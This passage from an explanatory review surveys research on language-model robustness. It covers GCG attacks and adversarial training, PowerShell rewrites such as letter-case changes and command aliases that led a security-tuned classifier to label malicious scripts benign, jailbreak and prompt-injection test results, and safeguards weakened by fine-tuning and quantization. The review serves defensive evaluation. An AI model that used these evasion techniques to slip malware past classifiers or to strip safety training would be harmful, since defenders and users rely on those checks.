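Moving the hostile tokens mattered more than changing the method of choosing them. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* had suggested that a large model might learn a general rule, such as ignoring the last ten tokens if they look suspicious. The results for attacks near the end fit a slightly looser version of that rule, but the failure against attacks at the beginning suggests that what the model learns still depends on where the tokens appear. The researchers tested attacks at the beginning with only one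 seed, because they take more computing, so the details of those results are less certain.

The effect of moving the attack also depended on the task. Even the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion weights, stayed robust on the spam task when the attack tokens appeared 90% of the way through the text, but it did not stay robust on the harder task of choosing the more harmless reply.

The results for RandomToken training changed between versions. In the first, it gave models with more than 100 million weights a good defence against GCG, cutting attack success to below 25% after four rounds, while the best of the smaller models was still near 70% after ten. In the final version, attack success fell from above 95% to below 75% for the small models, and the large ones improved less. The final version used a harder test, with 128 iterations of GCG instead of 10, which may account for the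 reversal. In the second version, Howe and colleagues warned against reading much into the comparison, because GCG still succeeded more than half the time against most of the models.

Even so, the study has a small crossed design, since it gave Pythia models of different sizes both GCG training and RandomToken training. GCG training preserved the larger models' proportional advantage, whereas RandomToken training helped the smaller models more. The benefit of defensive fine-tuning therefore depended on the combination of model and training method, which a measurement of initial robustness can't capture by itself. The larger models remained more robust after equal relative amounts of RandomToken training, but the researchers attributed much of that to the models' initial lead.

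### When the attacker spends more

How models rank by attack success rate depends on how much compute the attacker uses. With enough iterations, GCG succeeds nearly 100% of the time against every model that has had no adversarial training, so these models all tie. After adversarial training, a weak attack can leave models tied near zero. Howe and colleagues therefore used a different attack strength for each task when they compared model sizes, and also measured how the success rate grows with the attacker's compute.

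To make those curves easier to read near 0% and 100%, they plotted the logarithm of the odds of success:

score = log₁₀(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the attack success rate

A rise in the attack success rate from 9% to 50% adds about one to this score, as does a rise from 50% to 91%. On this scale, success rose smoothly as the attacker used more computing, a much clearer pattern than the one for model size. On most tasks, each doubling of the attacker's computing raised the score less for larger models. On the word-length and password tasks, model size made little difference to this gain.

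The researchers express the attacker's computing as a share of the computing that went into pre-training the target. Running one iteration of GCG on a model ten times larger takes about ten times as much computing, but so did pre-training that model, since all Pythia models read the same number of tokens. The same number of iterations therefore represents the same share for every size. (A software fault undercounted the computing for some attacks on the largest model, and the researchers corrected those figures by hand.)

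Even a little adversarial training made Pythia models more robust on spam. Before adversarial training, an attack that used 0.0001% of the pre-training compute succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pre-training compute, ten times as much as the attack, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

The final version then measures how much more compute an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the developer does more adversarial training. For a model of any given size, doubling the developer's compute less than doubled the compute the attacker needed. If each doubling multiplied the attacker's compute by 1.7, for example, ten doublings would multiply the developer's compute by about 1,000 and the attacker's by only about 200. The attacker also needs much less compute to begin with, because one successful text may be enough, while the developer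 has to train against many.

Larger models shifted this balance towards the developer. In the final version of their paper, Howe and colleagues conclude that, if the trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will take more compute than defending it. In the second version, they measured the compute needed for a 5% attack success rate, found the two sides about even in some settings and the attacker ahead in others, and judged that adversarial training would not be enough on its own even for larger models. The final version's forecast extrapolates well beyond the model sizes they tested, and it assumes that the developer has trained against the attack the model will face. When they tested with an attack not used in training, extra adversarial training increased the compute the attacker needed by even less.

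## Llama and Foundation-Sec: one classifier before and after security training

The FAR AI researchers trained their classifiers to be harder to fool, but security-domain fine-tuning may leave a model more accurate and easier to fool. In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, Fetterman (2026) asked two language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, to label computer scripts as malicious or benign. Foundation-Sec, which Cisco trained on security material, made fewer mistakes on the original scripts. But when he rewrote malicious scripts without changing what they do, Foundation-Sec labelled 19 of the 153 new versions benign, while Llama labelled all 153 malicious. Fetterman works at Cisco Talos, the company's threat research group, so he was reporting a weakness in his employer's model.

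### How the two models are related

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct were both trained from Llama 3.1 8B, a pre-trained model without instruction tuning. Meta instruction-tuned it to produce Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while Cisco trained it in two stages of its own to produce Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct. Fetterman nevertheless treats Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base model and Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct as its fine-tuned version.

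The first stage was continued pre-training, a form of fine-tuning that applies the method of pre-training to new text, here about cyber security. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025) describe filtering more than 4 TiB of scraped files down to about 25 GiB of text, or 5.1 billion tokens, and giving extra weight to high-quality material on attackers' tactics and techniques. Afterwards the model was better at matching a reported vulnerability to the underlying type of weakness (72.0% correct, up from 63.0%), but its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 61.7% to 59.3%.

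In the second stage, instruction tuning, Cisco trained the model on example replies and then on people's preferences between replies (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025, *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*). The company relied mainly on the first stage for security knowledge and avoided putting large amounts of security material into the second.

Foundation-Sec's extra brittleness could therefore come from the security text, from Cisco's instruction tuning, or from the absence of something that Meta's instruction tuning provides. Fetterman attributes it to security training, arguing that a model trained repeatedly on certain commands in malicious contexts comes to depend on their exact form. The extra material on attackers' techniques makes this plausible, but he did not measure how often the commands appear in the training text or in what contexts.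 Cisco's blog post about the study adds that Foundation-Sec was not trained specifically to classify these scripts. Applying Cisco's instruction tuning to the original Llama 3.1 8B, without the security text, would help show which stage is responsible.

### Rewriting a script without changing what it does

The scripts are in PowerShell, a Microsoft language that both administrators and attackers use to control Windows computers. Fetterman grouped them into seven families by the suspicious command or option they contain. The three that matter most here are Invoke-WebRequest, which fetches something from the web; Invoke-Expression, which runs text as code; and IEX, the short form of Invoke-Expression. All three also appear in ordinary administrative scripts, so he paired each malicious script with a benign one from the same family to ensure that a model could not classify both correctly just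 by spotting the command.

On 74 of these pairs, Foundation-Sec labelled every script correctly and Llama got 95.3% right (141 of 148). Llama's errors were mainly false alarms on benign scripts. Foundation-Sec's perfect score may overstate its accuracy. Fetterman started with 380 pairs and discarded those in which either script got the wrong label, which left his main set of 293. If the 74 pairs come from that set, the filter may already have removed scripts that Foundation-Sec mislabelled.

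For the attack, he took malicious scripts that Foundation-Sec had labelled correctly and rewrote them in three ways. Automated checks confirmed that each new version was valid PowerShell and kept details such as web addresses and command arguments. The counts below come from a prompt that only asks for a label.

| Kind of rewrite | Rewritten scripts | Missed by Foundation-Sec | Missed by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
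| Direct, such as using a command's built-in short name | 44 | 6 | 0 |
| Reconstructive, where the script assembles a command's name as it runs | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| Switching between capital and small letters, which PowerShell ignores in command names | 63 | 9 | 0 |

As in the FAR AI study, an attack counts only if the model classified the original script correctly, so the attack success rate against Foundation-Sec is 19 ÷ 153, or about 12%. All 19 misses came from six techniques, which Fetterman used on 26 scripts in total. Foundation-Sec missed none of the 127 scripts rewritten with the other techniques, even though some of those techniques disguised the command much more heavily.

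The failing groups have only four to six scripts each. In four of them, Foundation-Sec missed all four scripts, but a technique with a true success rate of 47% would still succeed on all four about one time in twenty. The results show that these weaknesses exist in Foundation-Sec, but they provide little evidence of how often real attackers would benefit from them. Fetterman makes the same point and offers the misses as priorities for red-teaming instead of estimates of prevalence.

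Llama's clean record may also overstate its robustness. The test used rewrites of scripts chosen because Foundation-Sec had labelled them correctly, and nobody searched for rewrites that would fool Llama in particular. Mamba-2 looked fairly robust to fixed passages until researchers searched for passages that worked against it.

Even so, a red team that tried all 153 rewrites on Llama and retested only the successful ones on Foundation-Sec would have missed all 19 that work there, because none worked on Llama. The comparison has only two models, so it can't show whether security training would change how several starting models rank in robustness.

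Fetterman also tried a prompt that told the models to judge a script's overall purpose instead of its individual parts. The accuracy figures above come from this prompt. With it, Foundation-Sec caught every script that used the short name for Invoke-WebRequest, but it began to miss other disguised versions of Invoke-Expression, and its misses on 43 of the scripts with changed letters rose from 5 to 12. Llama still missed nothing. Under the same prompt, then, Foundation-Sec was more accurate than Llama on ordinary scripts but easier to fool, so a difference in prompts doesn't explain the contrast.

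### A detection route that both models share

To find out why the models differ, Fetterman looked at how each one reaches its answer. Both have 32 layers, numbered from 0. Each layer has 32 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier in the text, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the information at each position. The heads and feed-forward blocks add their outputs to a running total, called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. A circuit is a small set of these parts that together produce a particular behaviour.

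He measured each model's leaning with a margin:

margin = score for "malicious" − score for "benign"

The model labels the script malicious when the margin is positive, and does so more firmly as the margin grows. He then used two methods to interfere with chosen heads and measured how far the margin moved.

Patching copies the outputs of chosen heads from one run of the model into another. If copying them from a run on a malicious script into a run on a benign one makes the model classify the benign script as malicious, those heads carry enough information to produce that classification. Ablation disables the heads. If this reduces the margin on a malicious script, the model depended on them. The two tests can give different results because a model may have a backup route that produces the classification when the main one is disabled.

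In Foundation-Sec, the clearest route runs from one head in Layer 0 to three heads in Layer 12. Patching this route reduced the average margin from about 4.71 to 1.10 and changed the label in 87 of the 293 pairs. Patching a group of four heads in Layer 12 reduced the margin to about 0.89. Ablation had a smaller effect. Disabling a group of five heads in that layer lowered the margin by 2.17, a little under half. The route therefore accounts for much of the margin, though patching it left the label unchanged in most pairs.

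Fetterman describes patching as copying from a malicious script into a benign one, which should raise the margin, but he reports that it fell. Copying from benign to malicious would be expected to lower it. If he copied in that direction, the results are stronger evidence that the malicious verdict depends on the route than that the route is enough to produce it.

The average also depends heavily on one family. Half of the pairs contain DownloadFile, another command for fetching files. In those pairs, patching the route from Layer 0 lowered the margin by 4.84, compared with an average of about 2.4 in the other six families. Patching never changed a label in the smallest family, which has seven pairs, and Fetterman warns that his account is weakest there.

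Llama has a route similar to Foundation-Sec's. The same Layer 0 head appeared in 14 of the 18 exploratory pairs, and the strongest later heads were again in Layer 12. But the leading Layer 12 head was different, and the effect was spread across more heads. Patching a narrow set of Llama's heads changed the label in 11 of 74 pairs, and patching a broad set changed it in 36. In Foundation-Sec, patching either a narrow or a broad set changed it in about 25.

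Fetterman concludes that Foundation-Sec inherited its detection route and that security training concentrated it in fewer heads. Both models derive from the pre-trained Llama 3.1 8B, which is the most likely source of the shared route, though he did not examine that model. If so, the route persisted through Meta's and Cisco's quite different training, even though the resulting models differ in robustness. Fine-tuned models can therefore share something learned in pre-training without being equally robust.

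### How the signal reverses

Fetterman found that the detection route still responded when Foundation-Sec missed a script that used the short name for Invoke-WebRequest instead of the familiar full name. The Layer 12 heads responded as they do to malicious scripts. The change was in the feed-forward blocks, which added a signal in the opposite direction, and by Layer 13 the running total favoured the benign label.

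As an invented example, suppose the heads add 3 to the margin and the feed-forward blocks subtract 5. The result is −2, so the model labels the script benign even though its detection route worked normally. The scripts that assemble the name of Invoke-Expression as they run showed the same pattern, but Llama's running total on them stayed on the malicious side.

Changing the letter case of a command makes no difference to PowerShell, but a language model splits the unfamiliar spelling into different tokens. Llama and Foundation-Sec split text in the same way, so the splitting can't explain why only one of them fails. The difference must come from how their trained weights process those tokens.

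The account of where the opposing signal comes from is less complete. Fetterman traces it to the feed-forward blocks of Layers 0 to 12 taken together, and no single block explains it. He leaves open how the effect builds up across these blocks, and the evidence doesn't show how training produced the reversal.

### Two warning measures

Fetterman proposes two measures for finding weaknesses of this kind that fine-tuning may create. Both need only ordinary scripts, so testers would not have to write hundreds of disguised ones.

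The first is a linear probe, a formula that predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers, using fitted weights. His probe uses Llama's running total just before Layer 13 to predict how much each of four Layer 12 heads contributes to the malicious verdict. On scripts not used for fitting, its predictions correlated with the true contributions at 0.80 to 0.87. A team would then apply the same formula to the fine-tuned model to see which command families had the largest shifts in predicted contribution.

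These correlations are less impressive than they look because the running total before Layer 13 already includes what the Layer 12 heads have just added, so the probe is partly recovering a number from a sum that contains it. A harder test used Llama's internal numbers to predict how far Foundation-Sec's margin would fall when five of Foundation-Sec's heads were disabled. The correlation there was 0.41, which accounts for about 17% of the variation between scripts. Fetterman accepts that this is too noisy for individual scripts and recommends averaging by family. He doesn't report whether ranking the families by this measure would have put the ones that failed at the top.

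The second measure, the sign test (unrelated to the statistical test of the same name), blanks out the suspicious command and records whether the margin rises or falls. Each token enters the model as a list of numbers, and the test replaces the numbers for the command's tokens with the average over the whole vocabulary. A fall in the margin means the command was pushing the model towards "malicious", and a rise means it was pushing the model away. The warning sign is a family in which the margin falls for the original model but rises for the fine-tuned one.

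Only the Invoke-WebRequest family clearly fitted. Blanking out the command lowered Llama's margin by 1.60 on average and raised Foundation-Sec's by 1.13, with a rise in 14 of the 19 scripts. Foundation-Sec also missed all four scripts in this family that used the command's short name.

The test did not flag Invoke-Expression or IEX, which together account for 13 of the 19 misses. It also did not flag the FromBase64String family, whose scripts decode hidden text and account for two more. One correct flag is weak evidence that the test works, because four of the seven families had at least one miss, and a team that picked a family at random would have found a weakness more often than not. Under the prompt about overall purpose, the misses in the flagged family disappeared, while those for Invoke-Expression remained.

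It is also unclear why the test should work. Replacing the full command with a short name made Foundation-Sec rate the script as less suspicious every time, even though blanking the command out had the opposite effect. Fetterman's explanation is that the short name also disrupts how the model processes the rest of the script, and that this effect is larger. That may be right, but it means the test can identify a command family correctly and still wrongly predict whether a rewrite will raise or lower suspicion. He lists other security models and more command families as future work, and a second model would show whether the test flagged the right family only by luck.

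### Whether a different threshold explains the misses

Foundation-Sec may simply need more evidence to classify a script as malicious. Its average margin on malicious scripts was 3.75, against 8.15 for Llama. If the scores are ordinary log-odds, these margins correspond to odds of about 43 to 1 and 3,500 to 1 in favour of "malicious". A rewrite that lowered both margins by 5 would leave Llama at 3.15, still correct, but Foundation-Sec at −1.25, which is a misclassification. Foundation-Sec would then look less robust than Llama even though the rewrite had affected both equally.

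The accuracy results fit this explanation. Llama's mistakes were mainly false alarms, as expected from a model that leans towards "malicious", and Foundation-Sec gained accuracy by avoiding them. The two models could therefore differ in how they trade off false alarms against misses.

The patching results also offer some indirect support. In the Invoke-Expression family, an average fall of only 1.46 in the margin changed the label in half of the pairs. For Invoke-WebRequest, a fall of 1.92 changed it in 47%. For DownloadFile, a much larger fall of 4.84 changed it in only 20%. The most likely reason is that Foundation-Sec was already close to switching labels on scripts in the first two families. Those families produced 13 of the 19 misses, and DownloadFile produced none.

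A lower margin doesn't explain the Invoke-WebRequest result. The sign test measures how far the margin moves, which cancels out any constant difference in threshold, and the two models' margins moved in opposite directions, so the way Foundation-Sec handles that command has changed. For Invoke-Expression and IEX, the sign test shows no such reversal. A lower starting margin could by itself make the running total negative in Foundation-Sec but positive in Llama, so the threshold explanation is more plausible for those two families.

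Fetterman has published his code and benchmark, so other researchers could check this. They would lower Foundation-Sec's threshold for calling a script malicious until it raised as many false alarms as Llama, then count the misses again. If all seven of Llama's errors were false alarms, Foundation-Sec would then flag about 9% of benign scripts. If most of the misses disappeared, the bank could correct the problem by lowering the threshold, but its staff would have more false alarms to handle. If the misses persisted, the security training would have caused some real loss of robustness.

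### Refusing harmful requests

Foundation-Sec does much better than Llama on another measure, refusing harmful requests. Cisco tested this with 400 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection for red-teaming. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives results for Llama, Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct and a newer relative, Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. The report gives the share of requests that each model refused or handled safely. The table shows the remainder, so lower is better.

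| Model | System prompt | Share of harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None mentioned | 37.25% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | Cisco's default | 5.00% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | None | 45.75% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | Adapted from Cisco's default | 7.00% |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's first message. Cisco's system prompt tells the model to refuse harmful requests politely but firmly, and to refuse anything unrelated to cyber security. Many HarmBench requests concern subjects such as harassment or physical harm, so a model that followed the second instruction would refuse them as off topic, whether or not it recognised them as harmful.

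Adding the system prompt lowered the attack success rate against the Reasoning model by 38.75 percentage points, more than the 32.25-point gap between Llama and Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct. The prompt could therefore account for all of Foundation-Sec's apparent advantage. Without it, the Reasoning model did worse than Llama. Neither report gives a figure for Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct without a system prompt, or for Llama with Cisco's prompt, and either would make the comparison much fairer.

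These tests are also weak evidence of how the model would withstand determined attackers. Weerawardhena and colleagues describe an earlier run on 400 HarmBench prompts, in which 8% succeeded, as a test of "simple toxicity". They state that the model had no explicit training against jailbreaks or prompt injection, and they recommend adding a separate filter. The figures can't be compared with those of other studies either. Pandey and colleagues' automated attacks succeeded against the same Llama model only about half as often as HarmBench prompts alone did in Cisco's test. An attack method should raise the success rate, so the two teams must have used considerably different requests or ways of judging the replies.

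## Seven models fine-tuned on one cyber security dataset

Adel ElZemity, Budi Arief and Shujun Li of the University of Kent fine-tuned seven open models on the same cyber security dataset, CyberLLMInstruct, and scored each model's security before and after. Every model's score fell on every risk they tested. Llama 3.1 8B was the most secure of the seven against prompt injection before fine-tuning, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 1 is fully secure, and the least secure afterwards, scoring 0.15.

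### The dataset and the training

CyberLLMInstruct contains 54,928 pairs of instructions and responses. The researchers drew on industry reports, hacking competitions and public records of software vulnerabilities, among other sources. They deliberately included phishing campaigns, malware and known exploits, and added hostile prompts to test the limits of a model's safeguards. They then used two commercial language models to improve the wording, and ElZemity checked samples by hand.

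Malware accounts for 35% of the pairs and phishing and other social engineering for 25%. The rest cover topics such as password attacks and attacks that overload a website. These figures don't show what share of the dataset is malicious, since a pair about malware could explain how to remove it or how to write it. The researchers first described the dataset as a mixture of benign and malicious material that includes malware code. But in a follow-up, *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) call the whole dataset "pseudo-malicious", meaning that it describes attacks step by step or in pseudo-code but contains no actual harmful code. Under either description, some of the pairs train a model to answer requests it was previously trained to refuse.

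The seven models range from Phi 3 Mini, with 3.8 billion weights, to Llama 2 70B. The researchers trained each model on the dataset ten times over at the same learning rate, updating the weights after every eight examples, for about 68,700 updates per model. The largest model may still have been trained differently, because the researchers describe a computing cluster with one 80 GB Nvidia chip, and the weights of a 70B model take up about 140 GB at the 16-bit precision they report. They must have compressed the model or used some other arrangement.

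The training improved the models' knowledge of security. On a 10,000-question quiz, Llama 3.1 8B went from 71% to 89% correct and Mistral 7B from 75% to 89%.

### How the researchers scored security

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, keeps a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. The researchers tested the models for all ten with DeepEval, an open-source testing tool. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the attacks and GPT-4o judged the replies. The researchers combined 25 specific weaknesses with 11 ways of strengthening an attack, such as encoding the request or spreading it over several messages, to make 275 attacks. None of the attacks came from CyberLLMInstruct. Each model received a score for each risk, from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (fully secure).

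OWASP's definition of prompt injection covers any input that maliciously manipulates a model's behaviour, including jailbreaks and instructions hidden in a document. Some of the other scores are harder to interpret. For example, the supply-chain risk concerns tampering with training data or software, and the researchers could assess it only indirectly, through attacks designed to test other risks.

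### Ranking the models on prompt injection

The table gives the published prompt-injection scores. Rank 1 is the most secure, and d is the rank before fine-tuning minus the rank after.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Rank before | Rank after | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.95 | 0.15 | 1 | 7 | −6 | 36 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.92 | 0.35 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 2.25 |
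| Phi 3 Mini 3.8B | 0.88 | 0.40 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.87 | 0.30 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.85 | 0.20 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.25 | 7 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |

Mistral and Gemma have the same score afterwards, so each gets the average of ranks 4 and 5. The squared differences add up to 57.5, and with seven models Spearman's correlation is:

ρ = 1 − (6 × 57.5) ÷ (7 × 48) = 1 − 345 ÷ 336 = −0.03

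This formula is exact only when there are no ties. Correcting for the tie gives −0.04, which is still almost zero, so the models' order before fine-tuning did not help predict their order afterwards. Their average score also fell, from 0.88 to 0.27.

If the bank had chosen among these models by their starting scores, it would have picked Llama 3.1 8B, which was the worst of the seven after fine-tuning. Phi 3 Mini, which started fourth, would have been the best choice.

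Seven models are too few to establish much beyond that. The usual approximate 95% confidence interval for this correlation runs from about −0.77 to 0.74, so the data are compatible with a strong tendency either to keep the order or to reverse it. With seven models, a correlation must be at least 0.79 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The correlation here also depends heavily on Llama 3.1 8B, which contributes 36 of the 57.5 in the sum. The correlation among the other six models is 0.55.

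The starting scores are also close together, with five of the seven between 0.85 and 0.92. Even if each score came from all 275 attacks, chance could move it by about 0.04 either way, enough to reorder several of those five. Such noise tends to weaken a correlation, so a more precise test might have found more agreement between the scores before and after fine-tuning, but noise wouldn't explain a fall from 0.95 to 0.15.

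Model size predicted the final score somewhat better than the starting score did. Smaller models tended to finish more secure, but this correlation (0.63) was also not significant. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B are the same size, yet they finished at 0.35 and 0.15.

### Excessive agency and the other risks

Excessive agency is the risk that a model has more freedom to act than it should. The scores for this risk have no ties.

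| Model | Score before | Score after | Rank before | Rank after | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.25 | 1 | 7 | 36 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.90 | 0.32 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | 0.28 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.30 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.87 | 0.40 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| Phi 3 Mini 3.8B | 0.86 | 0.38 | 6 | 2 | 16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.84 | 0.35 | 7 | 3 | 16 |

ρ = 1 − (6 × 98) ÷ 336 = 1 − 588 ÷ 336 = −0.75

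The three models that started lowest finished highest, which is close to a complete reversal. But the starting order is very uncertain. This risk covers three of the 25 weaknesses, or 33 attacks, so one attack changes the score by about 0.03, and models next to each other in the starting order differed by less than that. A score of 0.92 isn't possible as a plain share of 33 attacks, so the scores must involve some further averaging or weighting.

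The same calculation for all ten risks, allowing for ties, gives correlations between −0.86 and 0.24, seven of them negative. Llama 3.1 8B again accounts for much of this pattern. It has the highest starting score and the lowest final score for every risk, though for one risk it ties with another model on each score. Without it, six of the correlations are positive and four are negative, and they range from −0.78 to 0.77. The ten correlations also aren't independent, because they all come from the same seven models.

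### A second test of the same dataset

In their follow-up, ElZemity and colleagues got a very different result about ranking. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and a small DeepSeek R1 model for three passes through the data instead of ten, about 10,300 updates in all. They tested the models with garak, an Nvidia red-teaming tool that runs fixed sets of attacks. The 14,395 tests covered seven of the ten OWASP risks, and they averaged the results of five runs. They also trained a separate copy of each model on a reworded version of the data. The table gives the share of prompt-injection tests that each model failed, so lower is better.

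| Model | Before | After the original data | After the reworded data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.8% | 71.4% | 5.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.6% | 63.2% | 4.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.1% | 68.7% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 9.5% | 72.0% | 4.2% |

The original data again caused a large loss of robustness, but the models' order changed less. Gemma went from first to third, Llama and Mistral each moved up one place, and DeepSeek stayed last, which gives a correlation of 0.4. For each of the other six risks, the four models ranked in the same order before and after fine-tuning, a correlation of 1.

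The two studies disagree partly about the models before any fine-tuning. On prompt injection, Gemma had the lowest starting score of the seven models in the first study but was the most robust of the four tested with garak in the second. Because the starting ranking changes with the testing tool, it is a weak basis for predicting robustness after fine-tuning.

The follow-up's results are also surprisingly regular, with the order the same for six risks even where the gaps are tiny. For excessive agency, garak made 60 tests per run, or 300 over five runs, and Gemma and DeepSeek differed by only 0.4 percentage points before fine-tuning, which is about one test. Chance variation would normally reverse the order of a few pairs this close.

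For the three models that appear in both studies, testing took the same number of minutes in each study, before and after fine-tuning. Mistral, for example, took 69 minutes before and 112 after. This would be a remarkable coincidence, since one study used 275 attacks and the other 14,395 tests on models with different amounts of training. The researchers may have reused the earlier timings, but the match makes it less certain that the follow-up is the independent validation they describe.

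### What the reworded data changed

ElZemity and colleagues made the reworded version by having DeepSeek-R1 add warnings about misuse, statements about legal limits, and an explanation of how defenders could use the information to each pair. The technical content stayed the same. They chose DeepSeek-R1 partly because it has weaker safeguards and they could run it on their own machines. Several other models they tried refused to process the material.

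On six of the seven risks, all four models ended up failing fewer tests than before fine-tuning. The exception was misinformation, where Mistral, for example, failed 16.0% of tests before fine-tuning, 74.6% after training on the original data and 20.8% after training on the reworded data. Security content therefore doesn't have to weaken a model's safeguards, and the way the training examples present it makes a large difference.

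This doesn't prove that the malicious examples caused the original loss of robustness. The reworded data adds thousands of demonstrations of cautious behaviour, so training on it is partly defensive fine-tuning and could have offset damage from some other cause. Training the models only on the benign pairs, with no added warnings, would test this more directly.

The same four models were fine-tuned on both the original and the reworded data. DeepSeek was the least robust of the four on every risk before fine-tuning, and still the least robust after fine-tuning on the original data. After the reworded data, it was the most robust on every risk, and the correlation between starting and final order fell to −0.4 for prompt injection and −0.2 for each of the other risks. If these results are reliable, starting robustness correlated positively with final robustness for one dataset and negatively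 for another on the same subject. DeepSeek may have gained most because a larger model from its own family wrote the added text, though the researchers didn't test this.

### Whether any fine-tuning would have done the same

Neither Kent study fine-tuned the models on unrelated material, so ten rounds of training on any material might have caused the same loss of robustness. Pandey and colleagues compared security examples with legal ones and found that the security examples did no more damage.

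Their other datasets show that the number of examples alone doesn't explain a large loss of robustness. Fine-tuning on 52,002 general instructions, nearly as many examples as CyberLLMInstruct contains, raised the average attack success rate only from 18.8% to 20.4%. Fine-tuning on their two harmful datasets, each with fewer than 5,000 examples, raised it to 42.5% and 61.7%. Malicious examples therefore look much more damaging than fine-tuning in general.

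Pandey and colleagues trained their models much more lightly than the Kent studies did, though. They stopped each run once the model's prediction error fell to a set level, so a model may not have trained on all of a large dataset. Their learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, was a quarter of the Kent rate. They also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A harmless dataset might do more damage with ten full passes and larger updates.

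The small loss of robustness after security training was mostly outside cybercrime. Successful attacks with GCG, the gradient-guided method, rose from 11 to 15 out of 80. Of the four extra successes, two involved copyright, such as reproducing song lyrics, one manipulation and one cybercrime.

Pandey and colleagues then looked for features of a dataset that predict how vulnerable it makes a model. Attack success correlated most strongly with longer responses (0.714), less varied vocabulary in the responses (0.714) and more toxic prompts (0.708). A separate classifier measured toxicity. They also estimated that toxic prompts affect vulnerability mainly by shifting the model's internal activity during training.

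A tool for screening datasets this way would be useful to the bank, but six datasets are too few to support one. The published significance levels are consistent with 18 data points, which would mean counting each of the six datasets once for each of the three attacks. The three results for each dataset aren't independent, because they come from the same fine-tuned model. With six independent points, a correlation of 0.714 would not be statistically significant. The two harmful sets also have more toxic prompts and longer responses than the general, legal and engineering sets, so it is hard to tell from the analysis which of these features matters.

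### Security quizzes without malicious examples

In a separate experiment, *AQUA-LLM*, Gungor, Sood and colleagues (2025) found a large loss of robustness even though they fine-tuned on ordinary multiple-choice questions about security. They trained six small models on either 850 questions from one collection or 116 from another. One of the six was Foundation-Sec-8B, an earlier relative of the script classifier described above. They also tested quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits (here 4 instead of 16) so that a model can run on cheaper hardware.

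GPT-3.5 wrote 50 or 100 attack prompts for each version of each model, asking for help with crimes such as phishing and spreading malware, and then judged whether the replies were harmful. Gungor and colleagues call these attacks prompt injections, although most people would call them jailbreaks. The figures below are averages over the six models.

| Version of the models | Average attack success rate |
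|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.25% |
| Quantized only | 77.92% |
| Fine-tuned on 850 questions | 76.25% |
| Fine-tuned on 116 questions | 84.08% |
| Fine-tuned on 850 questions and quantized | 71.58% |
| Fine-tuned on 116 questions and quantized | 64.58% |

Fine-tuning on quiz questions raised the average rate by 24 to 32 percentage points, so security fine-tuning can apparently do serious damage even without malicious examples. The smaller set did more harm than the larger one, which is further evidence that the number of examples is not the most important factor.

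Quantization alone raised the rate by almost 26 points, slightly more than fine-tuning on the 850 questions, even though it involves no new training data. These models' safeguards may be fragile enough that many kinds of change to the weights weaken them, whatever the training data contains. Gungor and colleagues did not fine-tune on quizzes about other subjects, so they can't show whether the security content contributed anything.

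They conclude that combining fine-tuning with quantization improves robustness, which is true compared with doing either one alone. On average, though, the combined versions were easier to attack than the original models. GPT-3.5 also wrote new attacks for each version, so the models didn't face the same prompts before and after. This adds noise, but probably not enough to produce an average rise of 24 points or more.

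The averages don't show whether the six models kept their order, and the changes varied widely between models. Gungor and colleagues report that quantization made one model as much as 16 times less robust. If that refers to the attack success rate, which can't exceed 100%, the model must have started at about 6% or lower, far below the average of 52.25%. In that case, a model that was much more robust than average before quantization lost most of that advantage without any new training.

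## Training models to resist prompt injection

ElZemity and colleagues taught models about cyber security and made them easier to attack. Fine-tuning meant to make models harder to attack can shrink a large gap in starting robustness between models, or even reverse it. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) applied the same two defences against prompt injection to three models. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, hidden instructions succeeded 39.5% of the time against Gemma-4-12B before training and 11.7% against Nemotron-3-Nano-30B. After one of the defences, Gemma's rate was 1.1% and Nemotron's was 4.0%. The bank's assistant would read emails and reports from outsiders, so its developers would have good reason to consider such a defence.

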